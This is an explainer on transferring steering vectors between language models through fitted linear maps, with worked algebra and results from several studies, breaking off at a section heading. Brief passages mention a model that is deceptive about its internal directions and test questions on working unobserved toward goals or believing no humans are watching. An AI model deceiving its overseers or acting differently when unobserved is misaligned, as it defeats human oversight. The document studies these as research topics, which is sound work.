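# Transferring steering vectors between neural networks through learned mappings

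## What is a steering vector, and why can it not simply be copied into another model?

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the internal activity of a neural network while it runs, to push its output toward some concept or behaviour. For example, a vector can make a language model turn most texts to the subject of weddings, or agree with whatever the user proposes, without changing its weights (the numbers it acquired in training). Two language models may write almost the same text but arrange their internal numbers quite differently, so a vector copied from one into the other usually has no useful effect. Since 2025, several groups have tried to translate vectors between networks. They run both networks on the same inputs, fit a map from the internal numbers of one to those of the other, and apply the map to the vector.

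### Hidden states and directions

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer the model holds one vector of numbers for every token. This vector is the token's hidden state, or activation. The design of the model fixes its length, the width: GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a width of 1,600. A layer computes a correction to the hidden state and adds it on. In the notation of Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*,

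$$h_{l+1}(x) = h_l(x) + F_l(h_l(x)),$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the hidden state for input $x$ at layer $l$ and $F_l$ is the layer's contribution. The hidden state is therefore a running sum of the token's initial embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and from the last of these sums the model computes its probabilities for the next token. An experimenter who adds one more term halfway up the stack changes what all the later layers have to work with.

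Steering depends on the empirical finding that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of hidden states. This finding goes back at least to 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found linear regularities in the word vectors of early language models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak form of the claim, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong form, that all or nearly all are. The weak form is enough for steering toward a concept, provided it holds for that concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that such a claim is well defined only for a given model, a given place inside it, a given definition of the feature and a given dataset. If one model has a direction for positive sentiment at layer 14, only an experiment can show whether another model has a counterpart.

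### Finding a direction and adding it

The simplest way to make a steering vector uses two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate" and subtracted one set of hidden states from the other. They then added the difference while the model continued the words "I hate you because". The model continued with a declaration of love instead of the insult it gave without steering. They made a vector for weddings in GPT-2 XL in a similar way. Adding it at the best layer raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

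A single pair of prompts is noisy, since the two differ in more than the concept of interest. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair is one multiple-choice question followed by one of two answer letters: one letter stands for the behaviour, say flattering the user, and the other for its opposite. They recorded the hidden state at the answer letter in both versions and took the average difference,

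$$v = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(p,\,c^+,\,c^-) \in D} \left[ a_L(p, c^+) - a_L(p, c^-) \right],$$

where $D$ is the set of questions, $a_L$ the hidden state at layer $L$, $p$ the question, and $c^+$ and $c^-$ the two letters. The wording of the question cancels within each pair. If the behaviour sits behind A about as often as behind B, the letter cancels too, over the whole set. The result is a mean difference, the commonest kind of steering vector. Pairing is a convenience: in general one takes the average hidden state on examples with the concept and subtracts the average on examples without it.

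To steer, they added a multiple of $v$ to the hidden state of every token after the user's prompt. They tried every layer, and layer 13 worked best in Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. When asked about eating only dessert at every meal, that model called it a great idea if they added the sycophancy vector with a multiplier of 2, and warned about sugar and fat if they subtracted it. In the 13-billion-parameter version, a multiplier of 1 raised the average probability of answers that accept correction or modification from 0.57 to 0.83, but it lowered the probability of sycophantic answers from 0.63 to 0.60 when it was meant to raise it.

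Large multipliers spoil the text, so the strength of the push needs as much care as its direction. It also needs a unit, because the raw size of hidden states varies wildly between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found that the average variance per dimension, among examples of the same class, was about 0.01 in Llama 3.1 8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Google's Gemma 3 12B. Taking square roots, that is a typical spread of 0.1 in one model and of 60 to 80 in the other. They therefore steer with

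$$T(h; w, a) = h + a\,\|h\|\,w,$$

where $w$ has length one, so that the strength $a$ expresses the push as a fraction of the hidden state's own length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) makes a similar correction even within one model, since the scale changes with depth.

Sadeghi and Becker also compare directions only at strengths that cause the same side effect, measured as the shift in the model's next-token predictions on unrelated, neutral sentences. Otherwise, a vector could look better merely because it has a stronger overall effect on the model. The same precaution applies when comparing a vector brought in from a source model with a native vector, one found in the target model itself.

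### Why copying fails

A steering vector cannot be copied between models of different widths. GPT-2 small has a width of 768, and a list of 768 numbers cannot be added to a list of 1,600. Padding the shorter list with zeros would make the addition possible but meaningless, because the fifth entry in one model does not correspond to the fifth entry in the other.

That is just as true of two models of equal width, and a little algebra shows why. Take a simplified layer $F(x) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x)$, in which $W_{in}$ reads from the hidden state, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function and $W_{out}$ writes the result back. Now rotate the hidden state with a matrix $Q$ that preserves all lengths and angles, so that $Q^\top Q = I$. Replace $W_{in}$ with $W_{in}Q^\top$ and $W_{out}$ with $QW_{out}$. The altered layer then computes

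$$Q W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}Q^\top Q x) = Q\,F(x).$$

The rotation cancels before the nonlinear step and is applied again after it. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) derives this, following Ashkboos and colleagues (2024). Making the same change in every layer, the embedding and the final read-out produces a model with identical outputs whose hidden states are all rotated. A steering vector $v$ from the original has to become $Qv$ in the copy, because $v$ itself points in some unrelated direction there.

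Training depends only on a model's outputs, so it does little to favor one rotation over another, and the random starting weights largely determine which one results. However, LayerNorm, a common component, subtracts the average of the entries, which singles out one direction in the space. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) also notes that trained models develop preferred axes in practice, which earlier work attributes to Adam, the usual training algorithm. But even preferred axes can come in any order, so two models that both have them would still not match entry by entry.

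*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) measured the mismatch between nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open model of width 512, each trained from a different random seed. McCann fitted the best rotation between one copy and each of the others. The average distance of these rotations from no rotation was 31.99, and the expected distance for a random rotation is 32.00. He then applied one copy's sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to break hidden states into separate features and rebuild them, to another copy. From the third layer onward, it did worse than always guessing the average hidden state. After one fitted rotation, it recovered 85 to 99% of the variance.

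McCann also copied three mean-difference vectors, for sentiment, a preference between names, and the size of numbers, without any correction. They changed the new model's output 1.8 to 10 times as much as the old model's. He calls this "inverted" transfer, but the measure shows only how much the predictions change, not whether they move toward the concept or away from it. The finding that copied vectors do not have the same effect in a new model comes from a single researcher working with very small models.

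### Swaps among fine-tuned relatives

The exception is models derived from the same trained model. If random initialization determines a model's coordinates, these models should share them.

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* with vectors for mathematical reasoning. They trained the vectors rather than computing them as mean differences. They started with a zero vector for each layer and used reinforcement learning to adjust the vectors so that the model answered more mathematics problems correctly, while its own weights stayed frozen. They did this for the base version of a model (trained only to predict text), its instruct version (trained further to follow requests) and, for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a version specialised in mathematics. Then they swapped the vectors between versions without a map. In the table, 1 means the swapped vectors raised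 the target's score as much as its own vectors do, and 0 means no gain.

| Target model | Vectors from base | Vectors from instruct | Vectors from mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B base | own | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B instruct | 0.94 | own | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B mathematics | 0.36 | 0.21 | own |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | own | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B instruct | 0.55 | own | −0.34 |
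| Qwen2.5-7B mathematics | 0.32 | 0.05 | own |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | own | 0.28 | no such version |
| Llama 3.1 8B instruct | 0.74 | own | no such version |

Thirteen of the 14 swaps helped, and the median swap kept about a third of the gain. In all three groups, vectors transferred better from base to instruct than from instruct to base. Shared coordinates alone would not predict this difference, so something else must contribute, perhaps what the target model can already do unaided. The ratios are less reliable where a model's own vectors add little, because a small change in score then makes a large ratio. Part of the effect may also be shallow. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector at only the last layer of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, it worked mostly by making answers open with the word "To". Appending "To" to the prompt gave about three quarters of the same improvement,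 and such a simple effect would transfer easily between related models.

The coordinates survive further training because fine-tuning starts from the ancestor's finished weights and usually changes them little. Rotating the hidden states would require every layer to change together, with no benefit to the outputs. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for this, though its purpose was to find a way to tell whether one model derives from another. One of its tests pairs up the internal units of two models by similarity and checks whether each unit's partner has the same number. The pairing comes out in random order for independently trained models and nearly in sequence for related ones. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, the paper's tests flagged all 69 related pairs. The related models included Llemma, a version of Llama 2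 trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as in its original training.

A model's coordinates change earlier in training. McCann found that a sparse autoencoder fitted to a Pythia model at step 3,000 failed on the same model at step 143,000 until he rotated the hidden states. The mismatch was slight between two late checkpoints of a much smaller model.

Other kinds of vector also transfer between related models. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (Stolfo et al., 2024) computed vectors for formatting instructions, such as writing only in lower case, in the instruct versions of Gemma 2 and used them unchanged in the base versions. At 2 billion parameters, these vectors worked better than those computed in the base model itself. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) swapped safety vectors without a mapping between the 14- and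 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, which have equal widths. The swap improved both models' safety scores, though the paper does not establish why.

### What a translation would offer

An early proposal to translate a direction between models came up in a forum discussion. The post *Toy Problem* asked how GPT could write detective stories using a simple model's rough notion of the genre without also inheriting that model's imprecision. A commenter suggested finding a "detective story" direction in GPT-2 small, learning a linear map from its hidden states to those of GPT-2 XL, and steering the larger model with the mapped direction. The commenter doubted that GPT-2 small was capable enough for the experiment to work, but the reasoning still holds. Neither the direction nor the map would have been tuned on the larger model's output, so if that model wrote detective stories anyway, it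 would be decent evidence that the two models hold corresponding notions of the genre. The commenter also had a safety motive. A direction found inside a powerful model might not do what it appears to do, for instance because the model is deceptive, and a direction mapped from a weaker model offers a separate way to steer it.

If steering vectors could be transferred, someone who found one in a well-studied model that takes little compute to run could reuse it in other models without collecting new examples for each. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) proposes training sparse autoencoders, which take a lot of compute to train, on a small model and then moving them to a larger one to avoid much of the computation. Bello and colleagues describe small models as a sandbox for studying phenomena that also occur in large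 ones.

Whether steering vectors can be transferred also matters for theory. The platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that networks trained on different data and for different tasks converge on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, two networks may arrange concepts in much the same way even if their coordinates differ, and a fairly simple map should be able to convert a direction in one network into the matching direction in the other.

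## How is a map between two models learned, and how does a direction pass through it?

Researchers run the source model, A, and the target model, B, on the same texts, record a hidden state from each at a chosen layer, and fit a map that predicts B's hidden states from A's. Then they multiply A's steering vector by the map's matrix, rescale the result to the size of B's hidden states, and look for a strength at which it changes B's behaviour without degrading its text. The texts used to fit the map don't have to be related to the vector's concept.

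### Pairing hidden states

If two models share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, each token gives a pair of hidden states, one from each model, so a moderate amount of text yields millions of pairs. For base models, Bello and colleagues used ten million tokens from The Pile, a public collection of training text. For instruct models, they used a mixture that was one-third chat logs, because hidden states depend heavily on the kind of text. Chen and colleagues took up to 512 tokens from each of 180,000 web texts and left out special tokens.

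Models from different developers usually split text into tokens differently. A word that is one token in A may be three in B, so the fifth token of a sentence in A may have no counterpart in B. Bello and colleagues call this a major obstacle to transfer between model families. In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) fitted affine maps between the final hidden states of independently trained models, but they too left models with disjoint vocabularies to future work.

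Researchers usually avoid this problem by pairing whole texts or whole words instead of tokens. Sadeghi and Becker use the hidden state at the last token of each text. Language models process text from left to right, so in both models this state can draw on the whole text, however each tokenizer splits it. The drawback is that each text gives only one pair. They got 12,800 pairs from 6,400 Wikipedia sentences by using each sentence twice, once in full and once cut off halfway.

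*Atlas-Alignment* (Puri, Berend et al., 2025) combines the tokens of a text by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value that each coordinate reaches anywhere in the text. It uses these pooled values to connect several models to a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B whose features already have labels. A maximum depends on the axes, so if two models differed only by a rotation, applying that rotation would make their hidden states and averages match perfectly, but not their maxima. Puri and colleagues still got their best results with a rotation fitted on maxima. This may be because many of the axes in their experiments were individual neurons or autoencoder features, which often have a meaning of their own, and because averaging over a long text can dilute a strong response to one word.

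Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, use only words that are a single token in all the language models they compare, which leaves 13,369 of the 40,000 most frequent English words. They pair one vector per word instead of one hidden state per text. A later section covers this method.

The experimenter also has to choose a layer in each model. Most experimenters match layers by relative depth. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, chose layer 14 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma 3 12B, both about 44% of the way through. Chen and colleagues fixed a layer in the smaller model and searched the larger one for the layer that correlated with it best. They measured this with SVCCA, which drops the directions in which each model's states hardly vary and then finds how well the rest correlate after the best linear change of coordinates.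 Layer 6 of 12 in GPT-2 small correlated best with layer 10 of 24 in GPT-2 medium.

In their refusal experiments, Bello and colleagues tried steering at many layers and fitted the map between two layers, one in each model, where steering worked. This fairly tests whether the two directions correspond, but it is less informative for someone who wants to steer a model without first finding a native vector in it, because they would not know which layer to choose.

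### Least squares and its penalised forms

An affine map consists of a matrix $M$ and an offset $b$ such that $h_B(x) \approx M h_A(x) + b$ for a text or token $x$. Least squares chooses them to minimise the total squared error,

$$\min_{M,\,b}\ \sum_x \left\| h_B(x) - M h_A(x) - b \right\|^2 .$$

Let each row of $X$ be one of A's hidden states minus A's average hidden state, and let $Y$ hold B's in the same way. The solution is

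$$M = Y^\top X\,(X^\top X)^{-1}, \qquad b = \bar h_B - M \bar h_A ,$$

where the bars denote averages. Such a matrix can rotate a vector, but it can also stretch some directions, shrink others and change the angles between them. This freedom is useful if B really does represent some things on a larger scale than A. It is harmful where the data are thin. The inverse of $X^\top X$ divides by the amount of variation in each direction, so where A's states hardly vary, a little noise can produce huge coefficients. Hidden states in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries, and each entry of B's state needs a coefficient for every one of them. With 12,800 pairs, that leaves about three pairs per coefficient.

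Ridge regression adds a penalty $\alpha\|M\|_F^2$, where $\|M\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries of $M$. The solution becomes

$$M = Y^\top X\,(X^\top X + \alpha I)^{-1}.$$

Regression on principal components deals with the same problem by cutting directions off altogether. The principal components $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ are perpendicular directions in A's space, in order of how much the states vary along them. If $s_i^2$ is the total squared variation along $q_i$, keeping only the first $k$ components gives

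$$M = Y^\top X \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{q_i q_i^\top}{s_i^2}.$$

Both methods shrink the least-squares map's output along some directions. Ridge multiplies the least-squares output for $q_i$ by $s_i^2/(s_i^2+\alpha)$, and regression on principal components multiplies it by one if the component is kept and by zero if it is dropped. The table shows the result for three directions, with a ridge penalty of 100 and with two components kept.

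| Variation along the direction in A | Least squares | Ridge | Principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 1% | 0% |

A steering vector usually has components along many such directions, so shrinking some of them more than others changes the vector's direction. For example, if a vector is split equally between the directions in the first two rows, and B's coordinates are the same as A's, ridge keeps 99% of one component and 50% of the other. This turns the vector about 18 degrees toward the direction with more variation. Rescaling the vector afterwards restores its length but doesn't undo the rotation. Regression on principal components may delete a concept that lies mostly along a direction in which activations on ordinary text hardly vary.

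The size of the penalty therefore matters. Sadeghi and Becker chose it by testing on 3,200 neutral texts held out from the fit. Murphy and Brostow scaled the penalty to the variance of the source vectors, so that a given setting has the same effect whether a model's vectors are large or small. They then chose the setting whose predicted vectors were closest in direction to the true ones for words held out from the fit.

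### The Procrustes rotation

A Procrustes rotation minimises the same squared error, but only over matrices that preserve all lengths and angles:

$$\min_Q\ \left\| Y - XQ^\top \right\|_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q^\top Q = I .$$

Multiplying out the square leaves one term that depends on $Q$, the trace of $Q^\top Y^\top X$. A singular value decomposition of $Y^\top X$ gives the matrix that makes this term as large as possible:

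$$Y^\top X = U \Sigma V^\top, \qquad Q = U V^\top .$$

The decomposition finds pairs of directions, one in A (a column of $V$) and one in B (a column of $U$), along which the two models' states rise and fall together. The numbers in $\Sigma$ measure how strongly each pair is related. The rotation, which may include a reflection, maps each direction in A to its partner in B without using $\Sigma$.

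If B is wider than A, $Q$ maps all of A's space into B's without distortion. If B is narrower, no matrix can preserve every length, and $Q$ drops the directions in A that have no counterpart in B. It also drops directions if there are fewer pairs than dimensions.

Because a rotation multiplies every direction it carries by one, it cannot blow up noise as least squares can. For the same reason it cannot correct a real difference in scale between the two models. Murphy and Brostow test a compromise that equalises the spread of A's vectors in all directions, rotates them, and then gives them the spread of B's vectors:

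$$M = C_B^{1/2}\, R\, C_A^{-1/2},$$

where $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the two models' covariance matrices, slightly smoothed, and $R$ is a Procrustes rotation fitted after the equalising. In their experiments ridge regression did somewhat better than a plain rotation on most measures, and this compromise closed most of the gap. They conclude that ridge gains mainly from rescaling axes.

As the ridge penalty $\alpha$ grows, the ridge map approaches $Y^\top X/\alpha$, and the rotation is computed from the same matrix, $Y^\top X$. The two maps then pair the same directions but weight them differently. The heavily penalised ridge map keeps the singular values in $\Sigma$ as weights, so it favours the directions that vary together most, while the rotation weights all pairs equally.

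Puri and colleagues found a much larger difference, in favor of the rotation. They steered the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 19 toward ten concepts and measured how many more continuations expressed the concept at the best steering strength, from 0 for no improvement to 100 for every continuation. The rotation scored 43, linear regression 5 and random directions 3. More data improved the rotation but eventually made the regression worse at finding the feature for a given concept. Regression did this well with 10,000 texts and badly with more.

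Their result may be partly due to how they apply the map. Before multiplying, they rescale each row of the matrix to length one. This doesn't change their rotation, whose rows already have length one, but it overwrites the scale that a regression has fitted for each coordinate. Their result is therefore good evidence for rotations but weaker evidence against regression as others use it.

### Maps fitted in both directions, and nonlinear maps

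Chen and colleagues train two affine maps together, $T_\uparrow$ from the smaller model to the larger and $T_\downarrow$ back again. For each token they add up four squared errors:

$$\begin{aligned}
&\|T_\uparrow(h_A) - h_B\|^2 + \|T_\downarrow(h_B) - h_A\|^2 \\
&\quad + \alpha\,\|T_\downarrow(T_\uparrow(h_A)) - h_A\|^2 + \alpha\,\|T_\uparrow(T_\downarrow(h_B)) - h_B\|^2 .
\end{aligned}$$

The terms on the second line push the two maps to undo each other, and a value of about 1 for $\alpha$ worked best in Chen and colleagues' tests. The maps cannot undo each other completely if the models' widths differ. Gemma 2 2B has a width of 2,304 and Gemma 2 9B a width of 3,584, so the outputs of a linear map from the smaller model to the larger one span at most 2,304 of the larger model's dimensions. When they sent the smaller model's hidden states up and back down, its error in predicting the next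 token rose by less than 1%. Sending the larger model's states down and back up raised that model's error by 13%.

A nonlinear map, such as a small neural network, can fit relations that no matrix can. Gorbett and Jana suggest that nonlinear maps might recover quality where linear ones fail. However, a nonlinear map $f$ does not send a direction $d$ to a single direction, since $f(h+d) - f(h)$ depends on the starting point $h$. With $f(h) = h^2$ in one dimension, a push of 1 becomes 3 if it starts from $h=1$ and 7 if it starts from $h=3$. The experimenter must either compute a new push for every token or use an average. Steering also moves hidden states away from the map's training data, where a flexible function can give unreliable outputs.

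A successful transfer also shows less about the two models when the map is more flexible, because a sufficiently flexible map might have learned the correspondence itself. Bello and colleagues report that Oozeer and colleagues (2025) mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder, had mixed or negative results with affine maps, and trained their map on the same data they used to derive the steering vectors.

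Training the map on the concept's own examples is risky, even with least squares. Suppose a linear function of $h_A$ equals 1 for every example with the concept and 0 for every other example. Such a function always exists if A has more dimensions than there are examples and the examples' activations are linearly independent. The errors of a least-squares fit are uncorrelated with every linear function of its inputs, so here they average zero within each group. The map therefore sends A's two group averages exactly to B's, and the transferred mean difference is identical to the native one. The transferred vector would then steer as well as the native vector, even if the two models had nothing else in common.

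Fitting the map on neutral text avoids this, but the map may then be less accurate on text about the concept being transferred. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48 to 70% of the variance in B's hidden states on new neutral text, but only 13 to 47% on texts about the concepts they transferred. A poor transfer result could therefore be due to errors in the map.

### Sending a steering vector through the map

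A steering vector is a displacement: it moves a hidden state from $h$ to $h+d$. The map sends the first point to $Mh+b$ and the second to $M(h+d)+b$, and the difference between them is

$$\big(M(h+d)+b\big) - \big(Mh+b\big) = Md .$$

The offset cancels, so the transferred vector is $Md$. For the same reason, mapping a mean difference gives the same result as mapping all the examples and then taking the mean difference.

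Suppose a state $(x, y)$ in model A corresponds to $(10x, y)$ in model B. The steering vector $(1, 1)$ then maps to $(10, 1)$. If B's first coordinate also includes a constant 50, so that its states are $(10x+50, y)$, the steering vector still maps to $(10, 1)$. Adding the offset to the mapped vector would wrongly give $(60, 1)$. It would also turn the opposite vector, $(-1, -1)$, into $(40, -1)$, which pushes the first coordinate up instead of down.

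Sadeghi and Becker leave out the offset, as do Chen and colleagues. Bello and colleagues, who call the matrix $\mathbf{A}$ and the offset $\mathbf{p}$, write the transferred vector as $\mathbf{A}v + \mathbf{p}$. Taken literally, this formula adds the same vector $\mathbf{p}$ for every concept. Their transferred vectors did steer the target model, so the offset was probably small or absent from the code.

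### Why a probe takes the reverse route

A probe is also a direction, but its job is to read. It turns a hidden state into a score, $w^\top h_A$, which is high if the concept is present. To use A's probe on model B, one has to bring B's hidden state back into A's coordinates and read it there. Let $N$ and $c$ be the matrix and offset of a reverse map, so that $h_A \approx N h_B + c$. Then

$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top (N h_B + c) = (N^\top w)^\top h_B + w^\top c .$$

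The probe for B is therefore $N^\top w$, the transpose of the reverse map times the original probe. The last term adds the same constant to every score, so it does not change how the probe ranks texts.

In the example, the reverse map divides the first coordinate by 10. The probe $(1, 1)$, which computes $x + y$ in A, becomes $(0.1, 1)$. Applied to B's state $(10x, y)$, it gives $0.1 \times 10x + y = x + y$. Sending the probe through the forward map, as if it were a steering vector, would instead give $(10, 1)$, which computes $100x + y$ and depends almost entirely on $x$. It would be just as bad to steer B with $(0.1, 1)$, because that push corresponds to $(0.01, 1)$ in A and hardly moves $x$.

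So two vectors that are identical in A have to part ways in B. The cosine between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, is

$$\frac{10 \times 0.1 + 1 \times 1}{\sqrt{10^2+1^2}\ \sqrt{0.1^2+1^2}} = \frac{2}{10.1} \approx 0.2 ,$$

an angle of nearly 80 degrees. What survives is the effect of the one on the other. In A, steering by $(1,1)$ raises the probe's score by $1+1 = 2$. In B, steering by $(10,1)$ raises the score of the probe $(0.1, 1)$ by $10 \times 0.1 + 1 = 2$ as well. This holds for any invertible map $M$ with its exact inverse as the reverse map, because $(M^{-\top}w)^\top (Md) = w^\top d$. Murphy and Brostow make the same point about changes of coordinates within one model: only such products are independent of the coordinates, while lengths and angles are not.

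The two rules give the same result when the map is a rotation, because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose, and transposing it again gives back the rotation. The choice of rule therefore matters only to the extent that the real relation between two models involves stretching. Sadeghi and Becker applied the wrong rule as a check, and it made steering vectors weaker in all twelve comparisons.

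They fit the reverse map separately instead of inverting the forward one. No inverse exists if the widths differ, and even at equal widths the inverse differs from a fitted reverse map. Regression shrinks its predictions toward the mean. If a coordinate in A has a correlation of 0.7 with one in B, mapping it to B and back by regression multiplies it by $0.7^2$, or about a half. An exact inverse would instead magnify whatever the forward map had shrunk, including noise.

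### Rescaling the vector and choosing its strength

This effect also tends to make a transferred vector too short. Sadeghi and Becker therefore keep only the direction of $Md$ and scale the push to B's hidden state, as they do for a native vector.

Chen and colleagues set the strength separately for each token. They rescale the transferred vector to length one, call it $v$, and compute

$$h' = h + \left(\bar z - h^\top v\right) v ,$$

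where $\bar z$ is the average component along $v$ in examples of the desired behaviour. A token that is already far enough in that direction gets no push, and one that has gone too far gets a push back. They recompute $\bar z$ in the target model, which requires examples of the behaviour there. The method therefore saves less work than a transfer that uses only neutral text.

Puri and colleagues shrink each steered hidden state back to its original length, so that only its direction changes:

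$$h' = (h + \lambda v)\,\frac{\|h\|}{\|h + \lambda v\|} .$$

Steering strength can decide which map looks best. Murphy and Brostow moved vectors from language models into a model that answers questions about photographs, to make it name an object other than the one pictured. At a strength of 0.05, ridge regression succeeded in 85% of tests and a rotation in 72%. When they tuned the strength separately for each map, using objects that were not in the test, the rotation reached 87% and ridge regression 84%. The tuning has to use separate examples because picking the best strength on the test itself would inflate the score of whichever vector benefited most from chance.

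### What to compare a transferred vector with

The natural yardstick is the native vector. If $S_B(v)$ is the effect of steering B with $v$, and $\Delta\mu_A$ and $\Delta\mu_B$ are the two models' mean differences for the same concept, Sadeghi and Becker report

$$\rho = \frac{S_B(M\Delta\mu_A)}{S_B(\Delta\mu_B)} .$$

A ratio of 1 means that the transferred vector works as well as the native one. The ratio can be misleading if the native vector is poor, since even a weak transferred vector may then score well. Chen and colleagues ran into this problem when they steered Gemma 2 9B to answer in other languages. For several languages, the native vector hardly worked and the transferred one did better. Reporting both effects along with their ratio is safer.

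Another comparison is with a random direction, because steering in any direction can change behaviour somewhat. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward answering "I don't know", without any transfer. On questions where a model's wrong answers varied between attempts, the native vector raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, while a random direction raised it by 7, 9 and 1. Without this comparison, a transferred vector that raised the share by 8 points might have seemed modestly successful.

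Random directions are a fairly weak baseline, however, because most directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have little to do with what the model normally computes. A map fitted on shuffled pairs is a harder test. The experimenter pairs A's hidden state for one text with B's hidden state for another, fits the map, and sends the steering vector through it. Shuffling preserves each model's average hidden state and typical directions of variation, and removes only the correspondence between the two models. If the vector still steers B toward the concept, the correspondence cannot be the reason. When Murphy and Brostow shuffled pairs of words this way, the transferred vectors' effects on other words no longer resembled those of the native vectors at all.

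Shuffling also helps judge how closely a transferred vector points toward the native one. Sadeghi and Becker shuffled the labels in A, so that the "mean difference" separated two arbitrary groups of texts, then mapped it to B and computed its cosine with B's real mean difference. The 95th percentile of these cosines ranged from 0.12 to 0.66, depending on the pair of models and the concept. A cosine of 0.6 can arise by chance even in a space of thousands of dimensions, because hidden states vary mainly along a few directions, which two differences between groups of texts can easily share.

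Finally, all these vectors need to have the same side effect, as in comparisons within one model. Sadeghi and Becker measure it as

$$K = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{N}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is a set of 200 neutral sentences, $p_0$ and $p_T$ are B's probabilities for the next token without and with steering, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. They steer with each vector at six strengths and estimate its effect at the strength where $K$ reaches a fixed budget. For small pushes $K$ grows with the square of the strength, so they interpolate using $\sqrt{K}$. The budget is the side effect of the native vector at a modest strength. Even so, two vectors that disturb neutral sentences equally may differ in how much they disrupt the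 task itself.

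## Can a small model's direction steer a larger model of the same family?

Some directions from a small model can steer a larger model of the same family. With a fitted linear map, a vector from Google's Gemma 2 2B makes Gemma 2 9B answer in German about as often as the larger model's own German vector does. A vector from Alibaba's 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 shortens the reasoning of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Other vectors lose nearly all their effect when transferred, including the Gemma vector for Greek, even though each Gemma model's own Greek vector works well.

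Models in the same family usually share a tokenizer and have similar training data, but each size starts from its own random weights and so has its own coordinates. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives indirect evidence. Qwen2.5 students of several sizes were trained on lists of numbers from a 7-billion-parameter teacher with a preference for cats. A student from the same original training run as the teacher showed the preference in 68% of its answers, up from 2%. For students with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 14 billion parameters, the share changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. If the preference is passed on as a steering vector, as the paper's title implies, then it doesn't transfer to a model of another size without a map.

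### From Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B

Bello and colleagues fitted an affine map from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B to layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They steered the larger model toward writing in capital letters, writing in French and mentioning dogs. In one example, the unsteered model continued a passage with talk of a new religion. The model steered with the dog vector wrote "you're a dog-catcher in this neighborhood!" and then mentioned a puppy's first obedience trial.

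For these three behaviours, they looked up features with the right labels in a sparse autoencoder for the 2B model instead of using mean differences. They then compared two maps that predict the 9B model's hidden state, one from the 2B model's hidden state and the other from the values of all the autoencoder's features. The feature map had a lower error on held-out text (5.44 against 5.94), and its vectors steered better.

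Bello and colleagues had expected this, because recovering the features from the hidden state may lose information. But the autoencoder computes its features from the hidden state, so they can't contain information that the hidden state lacks. A simpler explanation is that the feature map is more flexible, since it has 16,384 inputs instead of 2,304 and the step from hidden state to features is nonlinear.

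The feature map also depends more on the larger model. It has one vector for each feature, and the fit estimates the dog vector from how the 9B model's hidden states change when the small model's dog feature is active. In effect, the small model labels the text, and the direction comes from the larger model's own hidden states. This is a useful way to get a steering vector, but weaker evidence that the two models' hidden states correspond.

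Their main numerical test used mean differences and 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's views and dispositions, for example whether it would work unobserved to reach its goals. For each question, they took the difference between the model's scores for the two answers, once with the 9B model's native vector and once with the transferred one. They then correlated the two sets of differences across questions. The average correlation ranged from 0.73, for a preference for immediate reward, to 0.98, for the belief that no humans are watching. The median was 0.89.

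These correlations are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear, because the model's unsteered scores vary widely between questions. Suppose the unsteered scores on three questions are −3, 0 and 3. A native vector that adds 2 to each score gives −1, 2 and 5. A transferred vector that does nothing leaves the scores at −3, 0 and 3, yet the correlation between the two sets of steered scores is exactly 1.

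The mean squared gap between the two sets of scores would show such a failure. It ranged from 0.005 to 0.096, so the typical gap was 0.07 to 0.31. That is a good match if the native vector shifted the scores by much more, but Bello and colleagues don't report the size of that shift or the effect of a random vector. In a separate test on refusal, vectors transferred from the small model to the large one, and vice versa, had about the same effect as native ones.

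### Twenty languages

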